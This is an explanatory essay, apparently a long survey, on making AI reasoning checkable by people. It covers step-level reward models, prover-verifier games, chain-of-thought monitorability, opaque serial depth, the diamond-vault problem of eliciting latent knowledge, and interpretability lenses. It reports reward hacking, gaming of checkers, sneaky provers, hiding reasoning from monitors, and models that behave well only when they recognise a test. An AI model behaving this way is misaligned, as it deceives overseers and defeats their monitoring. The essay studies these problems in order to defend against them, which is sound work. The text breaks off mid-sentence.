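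One problem asks for the numerator of a fraction equal to 2/5 whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. If x is the numerator, then x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, so 5x = 2(3x − 7) = 6x − 14, and x is 14. Suppose a model wrote 6x − 7 by mistake and answered 7. Checking only the final answer would show that the solution was wrong, while labeling each step would also show which line contained the mistake. Checking only the final answer would also give full marks to a solution that reached 14 by faulty reasoning.

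The main experiment worked as follows:

1. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions with one step on each line.
2. People labelled each step positive, negative or neutral, up to the first mistake. Neutral covered ambiguous cases, such as a valid but misleading step. The researchers favoured wrong solutions that their current checker had rated highly, because these revealed its weaknesses. The training set contained 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.
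3. Another model based on GPT-4, the reward model, learned to predict the labels. It could then estimate the probability that each step of a new solution was correct.
4. The researchers multiplied these probabilities to get a score for the whole solution.
5. For each test problem, the first model wrote many solutions and the reward model chose the one with the highest score.

Because the step probabilities are multiplied, one bad step can give a whole solution a low score. Steps with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90 give a score of 0.85, but 0.99, 0.99 and 0.20 give only 0.20. Length also tends to lower the score. Ten steps at 0.95 score 0.60, while three steps at 0.90 score 0.73, even though each of the ten has a higher probability.

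The step-trained reward model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. A reward model trained on final answers did only slightly better than picking the most common answer, and it fell further behind the step-trained model as the number of solutions to choose from grew. Because the two models had learned from different data, Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller comparison in which both kinds of feedback covered the same solutions. They used the large step-trained model as the labeller to avoid the cost of more human labels. Step feedback again did clearly better. The step-trained model also did better on recent exam questions in physics, chemistry, calculus and competition maths, at 72.9% against 63.8%.

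The experiment shows that step labels can produce a better checker. Lightman and colleagues used the checker's scores only to choose among finished solutions and did not train the model that wrote them, so the experiment doesn't show that step labels produce a model whose reasoning people would endorse. They also worked on problems with known answers, whereas Ought was most interested in tasks without them.

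### What replaced the human labellers

Labelling steps by hand is slow and expensive, particularly when the labellers must be experts. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a common substitute. Software has a model complete a partly finished solution many times and counts how often the completions reach the known answer. If 14 of 16 completions succeed from one step but only 2 of 16 from the next, the later step probably contains a mistake.

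This makes labels easier to produce, but it changes their meaning. Lightman's labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and reasonable. The automated method still depends on outcomes, because it scores a step highly if that step tends to lead to the right answer. A step that no person would accept could therefore score well if the model usually recovers from it.

Researchers have also taken step checking beyond maths. *BioPRM* (2026) applies it to biological laboratory protocols. *PRO-Step* (2026) applies it to systems that look up documents before answering, where each step needs sound logic and support from the retrieved passage. The *PRO-Step* checker writes out its reasons before giving a verdict, so people can inspect its work too. Other groups train step checkers with formal verification tools instead of human labels, according to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*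 (2026).

However, learned checkers are not very dependable. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that they typically generalised poorly to harder maths and did worse than language models prompted to criticise a solution step by step. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on step scores can exploit flaws in the checker without reasoning any better. If the supervisor is a trained network, a model can game individual steps as well as final answers, although Ought had hoped that supervising the process would prevent this.

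### Writing for a weaker checker

Another approach rewards a model for writing solutions that a much weaker model can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues showed why such a reward might be necessary by training a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths and rewarding only correct answers. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

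To keep solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier, which had used about a thousandth of the computing power in its initial training. A prompt tells the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. Each round has two stages:

- The verifier learns to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones, using a mixture that includes solutions from earlier rounds.
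- The prover then learns to raise its score with the verifier. In the helpful role it earns rewards for solutions that are correct and convincing, and in the sneaky role for solutions that are incorrect and convincing.

The sneaky solutions go into the verifier's next training set, so a trick that worked in one round tends to fail in the next. In an example from OpenAI's summary, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly gave Shawna's age as 9 but gave 5 × 9 as 36. By the third round, its arithmetic was right but it set up the problem incorrectly, giving Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75.

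The game includes a sneaky prover because a verifier that sees only honest attempts could learn to reward a tidy style. Kirchner and colleagues wanted the game to approach completeness, where the helpful prover always writes correct solutions and the verifier accepts them, and soundness, where the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that a prover of the same kind could produce. Real networks satisfy neither condition perfectly, but the sneaky prover needed more training to find a convincing wrong solution as the rounds went on.

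The contractors also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though nobody had trained the prover on human opinions of its clarity. By the end, they could judge its work as well as they had judged the original model's, and it solved considerably more problems. Training became unstable when the verifier was about ten thousand times smaller than the prover, and a verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read.

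Making solutions readable limited the gain in accuracy, an effect the researchers call a legibility tax. The game achieved about half the gain that came from rewarding correct answers alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put final accuracy at 60% with the game and 80% when only correct answers were rewarded.

The evidence comes from a single set of school problems with known answers, and people given more than 45 seconds might have done better with the unreadable solutions. The contractors also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors as training went on. Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study had design flaws, but if the result holds, the training that teaches a model to write clearly also makes it better at deceiving people, so anyone using the method would need to be sure which role the model was playing.

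Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their method lost more accuracy than necessary because the prover had to solve the problem and explain the solution in the same text. Kim and Lee instead trained a solver only to get the right answer, then trained a translator to rewrite its solution in a form that a small verifier could check, while keeping the same answer. On 1,024 school maths problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%. A single model trained by a version of the original game was right 22.3% of the time, although Kim and Lee note that it may have done worse because it had no room to reason before writing its proof.

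The researchers used small, older models and did not ask people to judge the translations, so nobody knows how much easier the translations were to read. Readable steps were also supposed to be the working that produced the answer. A translation is not that working, though it can still help a reader check the answer.

### Why hard problems end up in writing

A model's written reasoning is more informative if the model cannot do the task without it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) base a case for AI safety on this idea in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The paper has about 40 authors, including researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

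Supporters of this view argue that the most severe harms an AI could cause, such as sabotage or copying itself out of its developer's control, probably require planning. Planning requires working memory to hold intermediate results. In the transformer, the standard design for language models, only written tokens carry results from the last layer back to the first, so a long enough chain of dependent steps has to go through the text. Because the model learned from human writing, it tends to use words in their ordinary senses. Someone reading the text should therefore have a chance to notice a harmful plan before the model carries it out.

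Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model's need to write out its reasoning from its tendency to do so. A model needs to write out its reasoning when it would otherwise fail at the task. It may also do so on tasks it could complete without writing, because training has left it with that habit. Models have written phrases such as "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, but researchers don't know how often the models needed to write anything to exploit it.

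A model is more likely to stop writing out its reasoning if it does so only from habit than if it needs the text to complete the task. If a developer penalises long answers to save money, the model might skip steps it used to write down. It might also stop revealing its reasoning if it learned that someone was monitoring it. When the model needs the text, these pressures can change what it writes but cannot remove the text altogether without making the model fail. A harmless-looking chain of thought is therefore weak evidence of safety on an easy task, because the model could have done any harmful reasoning internally.

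Even on a hard task, the argument shows only that a model must write out some of its reasoning. The model could write out the innocent parts of a plan and leave the incriminating part unwritten. Some dangerous actions may also need little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with important work. And as models become able to do more within a single pass, fewer tasks will require them to write out their reasoning.

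Korbak and colleagues are wary of process supervision, which Ought favored, for a related reason. If developers reward a chain of thought for being short, valid or inoffensive, the model may learn to produce text that meets those standards but reveals less about how it reached its decision. Showing the text to users could have a similar effect, because developers might come under pressure to make it look safe. Korbak and colleagues don't rule out process supervision, since it might make models reason more safely. They say that developers could reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability for a dramatic improvement in alignment.

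### Opaque serial depth

How much reasoning a model can do without writing it out depends partly on its design. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose measuring this by opaque serial depth. This is the longest series of computing steps, each depending on the one before, that a model can take without passing through readable text.

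As a simplified example, suppose a model has 100 layers and each layer can carry out one step. If a task has 1,000 steps and each needs the result of the one before, the model needs at least ten passes, because a single pass covers at most 100 steps. Every pass before the last has to hand on its result by writing a token, so the model must write at least nine tokens before it answers. For a task of 80 steps, it might not need to write any.

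The steps in this example must depend on one another. A person who adds up 1,000 numbers one at a time makes 999 additions. A machine can finish in ten rounds by adding the numbers in pairs, with 500 additions at once, then 250, and so on. The 100-layer model could in principle do that within one pass, so a task that looks long to a person may not require a model to write anything.

Layers are also an awkward unit, because engineers don't always agree on what counts as one and some layers do more than others. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead borrow circuit depth from complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems require. They break a network into simple operations that either combine two numbers, such as by adding or multiplying them, or transform one number. Operations that can run at the same time count as one step. For example, part of a network might multiply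 four inputs by four weights, add the products and apply a simple function. The multiplications take one step, adding the products in pairs takes two, and the function takes one, so the depth is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.

They then mark the points that people can interpret, such as the written tokens. For each marked point u, a function fᵤ calculates its value from earlier marked points, and the measure is the largest depth among these functions:

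opaque serial depth = maximum over u of Depth(fᵤ)

Depth here means the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the function. The definition limits the circuit's size, because otherwise a table listing the answer to every possible input could make almost any computation look shallow. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper limits on depth. For Google's Gemma 3 models, these range from 4,490 for the smallest they studied to 11,662 for the largest.

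A rough formula from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, shows where numbers of this size come from. The depth of a standard transformer is about

layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ context length + 17)

where width is how many numbers represent each token inside the model, and context length is how many tokens it can take in. With 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens, the result is 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. Doubling the context adds only one operation per layer, so the number of layers matters much more.

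Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found that this depth has grown slowly in recent years among models whose weights anyone can download. None of those that write out their reasoning exceeds 17,000 on Redwood's version of the measure. Developers have mostly lengthened reasoning by having models write more. Designs that pass internal states back through the network without writing them out could increase this depth sharply.

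### What the nine tokens leave out

A model with low opaque serial depth has to write something down during a long calculation, but people may not be able to read it. The nine tokens in the example could be ordinary words used as a private code. Korbak and colleagues expect the text to be readable because models are trained on human writing, not because of the number of layers.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on someone deciding which points are interpretable. They suggest testing whether a reader can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone, and looking at how the model was trained to produce that text. If it was trained mainly to imitate human writing, the text is likely to be readable, but this becomes less certain as developers add training that rewards only solving the problem.

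Redwood's version avoids this judgement by counting tokens as interpretable if the model first learned them from human-understandable material, even if later training has made its chains of thought illegible. Developers can therefore calculate the figure before they train a model, but a low figure doesn't guarantee that people will understand what the model writes, so they would have to check that directly. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes one inexpensive method, which is to give a grading prompt to any capable language model.

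The written tokens may also leave out most of the computation. In the example, each pass carries out up to 100 steps that nobody sees, and the nine tokens are brief notes between passes. A real model will usually write far more than the minimum, but the architecture doesn't force it to. Experiments on faithfulness are needed to test whether the extra text describes the computation accurately.

### Reasoning with the machine

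A person who reads a chain of thought sees the machine's reasoning but contributes none of their own. In *Rationalize*, Dasgupta, Battula and colleagues (2026) propose a shared reasoning space where the person and the AI both state their reasoning and can challenge each other's. They divide reasoning into eight elements taken from a framework for teaching critical thinking: purpose, question, information, concepts, assumptions, inferences, implications and point of view.

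Suppose an analyst wants to know why a factory's defect rate has risen. She tells an AI system that she is looking for a cause she can fix this month and that she assumes the inspection standards haven't changed. The system lists the records it used, infers that a new supplier is responsible and gives another possible explanation. Most current interfaces would let her accept or reject the answer. In a shared reasoning space, she could also say that one source was unreliable or that the system had ignored the cost of changing suppliers. The system could question her assumption about the inspections.

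People need different information at different stages of such work, so Dasgupta and colleagues describe four pairs of roles:

| Person | AI | What they mainly need to make explicit |
|---|---|---|
| Explorer, with a loosely defined problem | Guide, who suggests where to look | Purpose, question, point of view |
| Investigator, with specific questions | Informant, who gathers and analyses evidence | Information, inferences, implications |
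| Teacher, who corrects the system | Student, though the roles can reverse | Concepts, assumptions, information |
| Judge, who evaluates a decision | Advocate, who presents evidence and trade-offs | Implications, assumptions, point of view |

Feedback on individual parts of a system's reasoning could also help researchers learn what reasoning people endorse. A thumbs-down shows that a user disliked an answer, but a comment like "you are assuming these two causes are independent" points to a standard the user wants the system to meet. Over many sessions, such comments could show where a person and a system repeatedly disagree.

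*Rationalize* is a design proposal, and Dasgupta and colleagues do not report a trial of it with users. They point to existing tools that do some of what it proposes, such as Selenite, which gives users an overview of a subject and lets them reshape it. They also suggest measures for future studies, including how often the person's inferences conflict with the system's.

Such studies would need to check that the system's stated assumptions affect its answers. Dasgupta and colleagues count a model's built-in biases among its assumptions, and a model may not be able to report those. If the analyst corrects an assumption that the system listed but never used, she may believe she has fixed its reasoning when she has changed only its explanation.

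## The view that machines may reason differently if we can translate or check them

Other researchers would let machines reason in whatever way works best, even when nobody can follow it. People would then either translate the machine's findings into terms they understand or check its conclusions without examining how it reached them. Supporters think that forcing machines to think like humans, or to reason in steps a person can read, keeps them from discovering much of what they otherwise could.

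### What human reasoning would leave out

In 2016, AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol surprised both him and the commentators. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) cite the move as an example of knowledge that a machine has and people lack. They argue that most research on explaining AI misses such knowledge because it searches networks for concepts that people already have. Limiting AlphaGo to moves that experts would consider might have ruled out move 37.

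Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues (2021) make a more general case in *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to realise complex goals and see human intelligence as one of many possible kinds. People can consciously handle only a little information at a time, and psychologists have described more than 200 systematic biases in human judgement. People find it much easier to recognise a friend in a photograph than to multiply two six-digit numbers, while computers could multiply long before they could recognise faces. Designers could give an AI the same strengths and weaknesses as a person only by deliberately degrading it, which Korteling and colleagues think would be a mistake. They expect people to gain more from a machine that lacks human biases than from one that shares them.

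Keswani and colleagues, who want AI to reason as its users do, accept part of this argument. They cite research in which a machine with an unfamiliar approach caught errors that people missed and improved the joint result, but also research that suggests the opposite. Their survey also suggests that people will tolerate unfamiliar reasoning if they can understand it. When participants ranked different kinds of AI, their top two choices reasoned like people, but the third was a machine with unfamiliar reasoning that was easy to understand and adjust.

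Muttenthaler and colleagues moved an image network's concepts closer to human ones. Translation leaves the machine's concepts unchanged, so people have to learn them.

### The diamond and the camera

Asking a machine what it knows is the obvious way to translate its knowledge, but Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explained in *Eliciting latent knowledge* why this might not work. Most attempts to find out what a model has learned rely on some form of asking, according to *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, an introduction to the problem by the AI research group EleutherAI.

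They imagine an automated vault that guards a diamond. One network, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera and other sensors will show after any series of actions. Planning software then searches for actions whose forecasts look good to the owner. Some of these plans might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so the picture would look fine even though the diamond was gone.

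To forecast that picture correctly, the predictor may need to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal states, and in this sense it "knows" about the tampering. The final sensor readings can be the same whether or not a thief has succeeded. *Some hacky ELK ideas*, a forum post on the problem, points out that the predictor has learned which signs precede a theft, while people don't know what to look for.

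Developers could train another network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" They would train it on cases where people can check the answer. Two very different reporters could come out of this training:

- A **direct translator** works out from the predictor's internal state whether the diamond is there, and says so.
- A **human simulator** works out what a person looking at the camera would believe, and says that.

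| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it and leaves nothing | An empty stand | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | A diamond | No | Yes |

Suppose the training set contains 1,000 cases like those in the first two rows. Both reporters answer all 1,000 correctly, so developers can't use the scores to choose between them. But the owner needs the reporter for cases like the third row, where the answers differ. The doctor's two kidney rules had the same problem, because they agreed on every case in the records but described different values.

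Mistakes in the training data can make training favour the wrong reporter. If thieves had fooled the labellers in ten of the 1,000 cases, the direct translator would score 990 and the human simulator 1,000, because the simulator reproduces the labellers' mistakes. The blog Astral Codex Ten notes that even with perfect labels, the system might settle on either policy for reasons nobody can discover, or as if at random.

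Developers could add harder training cases, such as thefts that an ordinary owner would miss but experts with better instruments could label. But a reporter that predicted the experts' conclusions would still score perfectly on these cases, and it would still fail on a theft that fooled the experts. Christiano and colleagues consider a series of richer training sets like this and argue that none solves the problem.

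### When the machine's world has no diamonds

The direct translator also has a harder job than the table suggests. The Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report*, which announced the work of Christiano and colleagues, describes the core difficulty as learning how a machine's model of the world corresponds to a person's. A person divides the room into objects such as a diamond, a stand and a door. The predictor may divide it in another way that gives better forecasts, with no single quantity that stands for the diamond. A reporter would then have to decide which patterns in the predictor count as "the diamond is there", and patterns that match the diamond's presence in ordinary cases might not match it in strange ones. Researchers call this problem ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of things that a model of the world treats as existing.

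The argument also assumes that the predictor has the information. *Core assumptions of ELK*, another forum post, makes this explicit. If a predictor forecast camera pictures without representing what happened off camera, even a perfect reporter could not tell us what happened there.

Christiano and colleagues reached their conclusion through a kind of game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for a situation where it would fail. The breaker needs only a plausible situation, which suits researchers who want a method that works in the worst case. The game shows that training on checkable questions does not guarantee a truthful reporter. It does not establish how often real training would produce a human simulator, which is an empirical question.

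Some researchers accept methods that work in typical cases. *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero* reports Collin Burns's argument that methods that look for concepts without human labels should still work on systems that surpass people. These methods avoid the labelling problem because people don't have to supply answers that a reporter could learn to imitate. The post presents a study of the chess program AlphaZero as related work.

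### What AlphaZero had to teach

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts can be predicted from the network's internal states, although AlphaZero taught itself chess and never saw a human game. This overlap with human concepts may be smaller in the parts of a network that matter most for strong play. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network of grandmaster strength. They could read concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers that drive its play.

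Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people didn't. To check whether such concepts were likely to exist, they compared how the network represented positions from its own games and from grandmasters' games. At one late layer, it used 8,269 independent directions to represent the AlphaZero positions and 7,857 for the grandmaster positions. The raw AlphaZero positions were no more varied than the human ones, so the extra directions probably came from how the network interpreted them.

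Their search then had four stages:

1. They collected positions where two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. One version was stronger by 75 points on Elo, the rating scale for chess players, so these positions were likely to involve ideas that AlphaZero had learned late.
2. AlphaZero picks a move by exploring many possible continuations. For each position, the researchers compared the continuation it preferred with ones it rejected, and looked for a direction in its internal numbers that separated them. They treated each such direction as a candidate concept.
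3. They tested whether another network could learn the concept. The "student" was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than a fifth of the relevant positions. It studied some examples of the concept, then faced new ones. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They removed another 27.1% of the remainder because directions found in human games could describe those concepts as well as directions from AlphaZero's games could.

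Fewer than 2% of the original candidates survived. The comparison in the second stage amounts to solving

minimise ‖v‖₁, such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's internal state after t moves of the preferred line, z⁻ₜ is its state after t moves of a rejected line, and v is the direction. For example, a direction meets the condition if it gives the preferred line scores of 5, 6 and 8 after successive moves and the rejected line 4, 3 and 2. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the total size of the entries in v, pushes most of them to zero, so the concept depends on as few of the network's numbers as possible.

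The student network was a useful filter because it showed that a concept carried over to new positions. Students trained on examples of one concept improved much faster than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Brief training on a small set of examples brought the first group to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary self-play.

### The grandmasters' test

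Schut and colleagues then taught the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts to them.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
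|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to tempt Black to push a pawn at it, then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The detour looks like a waste of time, but the pawn's advance weakens the position of Black's king. White can then give up the queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop worth six together, and still come out ahead. The same sacrifice would lose if Black's pawn had not moved. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four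 afterwards.

The players knew each idea separately, including provoking a pawn move, but they did not expect the combination. One called it useful but "not natural." Schut and colleagues suspect that people learn early which ideas suit which kinds of position, and that this stops them from considering others. A machine that had learned to play like people might have picked up the same habit.

The study had only four players, and all of them received the training, so no comparison group shows how much they would have improved by practising on other difficult puzzles. The first set of puzzles may also have prompted them to look for strange moves in general. Answers were counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with the machine. That is a reasonable standard in chess, where AlphaZero's strength is beyond dispute, but Schut and colleagues acknowledge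 that the value of new ideas in science or medicine is harder to establish.

No one put the concepts fully into words. The researchers tried to describe them, for example as plans that exploit an opponent's weaknesses to improve the placement of one's own pieces, but they warn that these descriptions may miss much of the content. The grandmasters learned from examples instead, and their years of experience let them pick up a pattern from a handful of puzzles. Most users of an AI system would not have comparable expertise.

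### Unspoken words inside a language model

Language models may be easier to translate, since their internal states exist to produce words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) searched models from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, for concepts that a model is ready to put into words but may never write.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how small changes to an internal state affect what the model is likely to write at that point or later. A result from a single text would be misleading. If the text ends by asking for a colour, for example, a change that makes "red" more likely might reflect that particular request. The researchers therefore averaged the effects over 1,000 texts, which left the words that an internal state tends to produce in general. The calculation is

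lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

where h is the internal state at one layer and J is a grid of numbers that holds the averaged effects. Multiplying h by J estimates the final state that h would typically lead to. The "norm" operation rescales this estimate, and W, which the model already uses to choose its next token, gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The softmax function turns these scores into proportions that add up to one. The highest-ranked tokens form a short list of words, which the researchers read as concepts active at that moment.

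When asked to count to five and introspect deeply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 only counted to five. Inside the model, the lens found "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer, along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". In other cases, the lens showed that a model had detected a bug in code or identified search results as an attempt to manipulate it. The lens also found telltale words in two models that researchers had trained to misbehave. These included "secretly" and "trick" in one that tended to write malicious code, and "reward" and "bias" in one that catered to the biases of the systems that score models during training.

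To test whether these words play a part in the model's reasoning or only accompany it, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the internal states behind them. The model could still write fluently, understand its input and draw many simple inferences, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. They compare this to the way people can report and deliberately use only a small part of what their brains are doing. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a person who can describe a plan for a shopping trip but doesn't notice their brain adjusting their posture and breathing. The comparison comes from global workspace theory, in which the brain broadcasts selected information to many specialised processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether a model has experiences, and they note that the brain's workspace relies on feedback loops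 that a transformer lacks within a single pass.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache questioned the team about the findings while the work was under way. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they say that the report changed partly in response to their questions.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its internal states. Removing those states largely undid the improvement. This supports the claim that what a model is ready to say helps determine what it does.

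### How much the words explain

The lens translates only part of a model's reasoning. Most of the features a model represents lie outside the states that the lens reads, and the simple inferences that still work when those states are suppressed must happen elsewhere. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly uninterpretable. The basic version also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it can miss an idea that takes several words. If the word "trick" doesn't appear in the readings, that is only weak evidence that the model isn't planning a trick.

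A list of words also leaves out how the concepts relate. In the vault case, if the lens showed "diamond" and "fake", the model might have concluded that the diamond was fake, ruled that out, or merely considered it. The owner needs to know which. She could change the model's internal state and see how the forecast changed, but each test would answer only one narrow question.

Unlike the reporter in the vault problem, the lens isn't trained on people's answers, so training doesn't directly push it to reproduce their beliefs. But it detects what a model is disposed to output, which may be false if the model has learned to give the answers people expect. Gurnee and colleagues found many incriminating words that the models had not written, which suggests that this problem doesn't conceal everything in existing models. Their training experiment also shows that developers can change the lens's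 readings. If developers rewarded models for innocent readings, the readings might become less informative, the same risk that Korbak and colleagues describe for written reasoning.

### Trusting the record

People who doubt that translation will ever be complete can still judge a machine by its results. Korteling and colleagues argue that trust in AI should rest mainly on objective performance. Developers would verify that a system meets its specification and validate that it achieves the goals its users care about. For a system that reads scans, verification might confirm that it detects 95% of tumours of a certain size, and validation might confirm that doctors who use it find more cancers early enough to treat them. A system that passes deserves trust even if its workings are opaque, although it may still make mistakes. People already use aeroplanes and phones on this basis, without knowing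 how they work.

Korteling and colleagues also doubt that explanations are worth much, even from people. People often can't observe the process that produced their decisions, and they have no inner signal that distinguishes sound reasoning from unsound, so their explanations may be plausible stories made up afterwards. Korteling and colleagues ask whether a real black box might be more trustworthy than "a confabulating one." An AI trained to explain itself as people do could also learn to make up plausible stories, and gain trust it hasn't earned. They also cite the concern that demanding explanations could limit AI's benefits to what people can understand.

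The comparison with aeroplanes is incomplete because, although passengers don't understand how a plane flies, its engineers do. They can work out how it should behave in a storm that no test pilot has met. Nobody understands a large neural network in that way, so trust in it has to depend more on its track record.

A clean test record is limited evidence that a system is reliable. A system that fails three times in 1,000 on average would still have about a 5% chance of handling 1,000 test cases without a failure. If a hospital chain then used it for a million decisions, it could make around 3,000 serious errors. More testing would narrow the range of plausible failure rates, but confirming a rate no higher than one in a million would take about three million clean test cases, all representative of real use.

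### Proof in place of understanding

Mathematics offers a much stronger kind of check, the proof, which covers every case in its statement, including those nobody has tried. Testing individual cases can miss an exception. The expression n² + n + 41 gives a prime number, one divisible only by itself and 1, for every whole number n from 0 to 39, so a tester who tried those 40 values would find no exceptions. At n = 40, however, the result is 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

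Checking can also be far easier than discovering. If a machine outputs 83 × 97 as a factorisation of 8,051, anyone can multiply the two numbers without knowing how it found them. Lean extends this advantage to long arguments because a comparatively small program, the kernel, does all the checking. The kernel's result doesn't depend on whether the AI guessed, searched blindly or used ideas that no mathematician would recognise, so people need to trust only the kernel and the formal statement of the theorem.

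Mathematicians have learned little from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, but whether this matters depends on what they want the result for. Those who need only the theorem can use it as a step in another proof, while those who hoped to learn why smooth flows break down, and to apply the idea to other equations, still need the argument translated.

Formal proof has limits outside mathematics too. An engineer can prove that a railway's control software never sends two trains onto the same stretch of track, provided the track sensors work correctly. If a sensor fails, the proof is still valid, but the trains may collide. In the vault, software could likewise have a valid proof that it always acts to keep a diamond on camera.

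### When there is nothing to check against

Korteling and colleagues accept that AI does worse in circumstances its designers did not foresee, and that people cope better with unexpected events and loosely defined problems. They want people to keep enough skill to take over when a machine fails. But someone who judges a system only by its results may not learn that it is in an unfamiliar situation until the results turn bad. Following at least part of its reasoning could warn them earlier.

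A model's good record on tests may also give false reassurance if it behaves well partly because it recognises them. In some of Gurnee and colleagues' evaluations, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had identified the scenario as artificial. When the researchers removed those internal states, the model behaved maliciously in ways the ordinary tests had missed. These results may be a reason to question Korteling and colleagues' 2021 claim that AI systems serve people without any "hidden agenda."

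Some results, such as the long-term policy effects that Ought mentioned, arrive too late to help, and others can never be observed. If an AI gives a kidney to one patient, doctors can see how long she lives, but nobody will find out how long another patient would have lived with it. Researchers can estimate such differences across large groups. These estimates may show that a system's forecasts are accurate on average, but not that it chose correctly in a particular case.

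Even complete information would not settle whom the AI should have chosen. A system might predict perfectly how many years each patient would gain and still give too much weight to those years compared with time spent waiting. No later event will reveal the correct weight. Developers could test whether the system agrees with a panel of doctors, but agreement would not show that the weight was correct, and the doctors might reach the same choices for different reasons. A patient who objected to the decision would need to know what the system had counted for and against her.

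## How closely current models reason like people

The case for building human-like AI depends partly on how much today's models differ from people in their thinking. Researchers have compared people and models on their answers, errors, the effort they put into each problem, the steps they take, and how they apply what they have learned to new cases. A model can match people on one of these and differ on another.

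A pupil who works out 52 − 38 as 26 instead of 14 has probably subtracted the smaller digit from the larger one in each column. A model that gets as many sums right as she does may get different ones wrong. If it also answers 26, it may have picked up that answer from a web page about common mistakes. Both may take longer over sums with more digits, but that is true of almost any method. The model may also write out her steps, 8 − 2 = 6 and 5 − 3 = 2, after reaching the answer in some other way. A new sum is a better test of whether the model uses her method. Her method gives 226 for 352 − 138, but a model that had only memorised 26 as the answer to 52 − 38 would be unlikely to give that answer.

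### Gathering evidence and drawing conclusions

*Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) compares people and models on a game with four buttons. Each press shows red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show it 50% of the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, without knowing how many are left, and then names the button that favours red. In each round, up to three buttons are unavailable. Forty-six people each played 100 games on a graphical version, and the models played more than 55,000 games in text.

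A good player has to press informative buttons and then draw the right conclusion from the results. Probability theory gives the best conclusion exactly. Each button starts with a 25% chance of being the biased one. If the player presses A and sees red, the chance for A becomes

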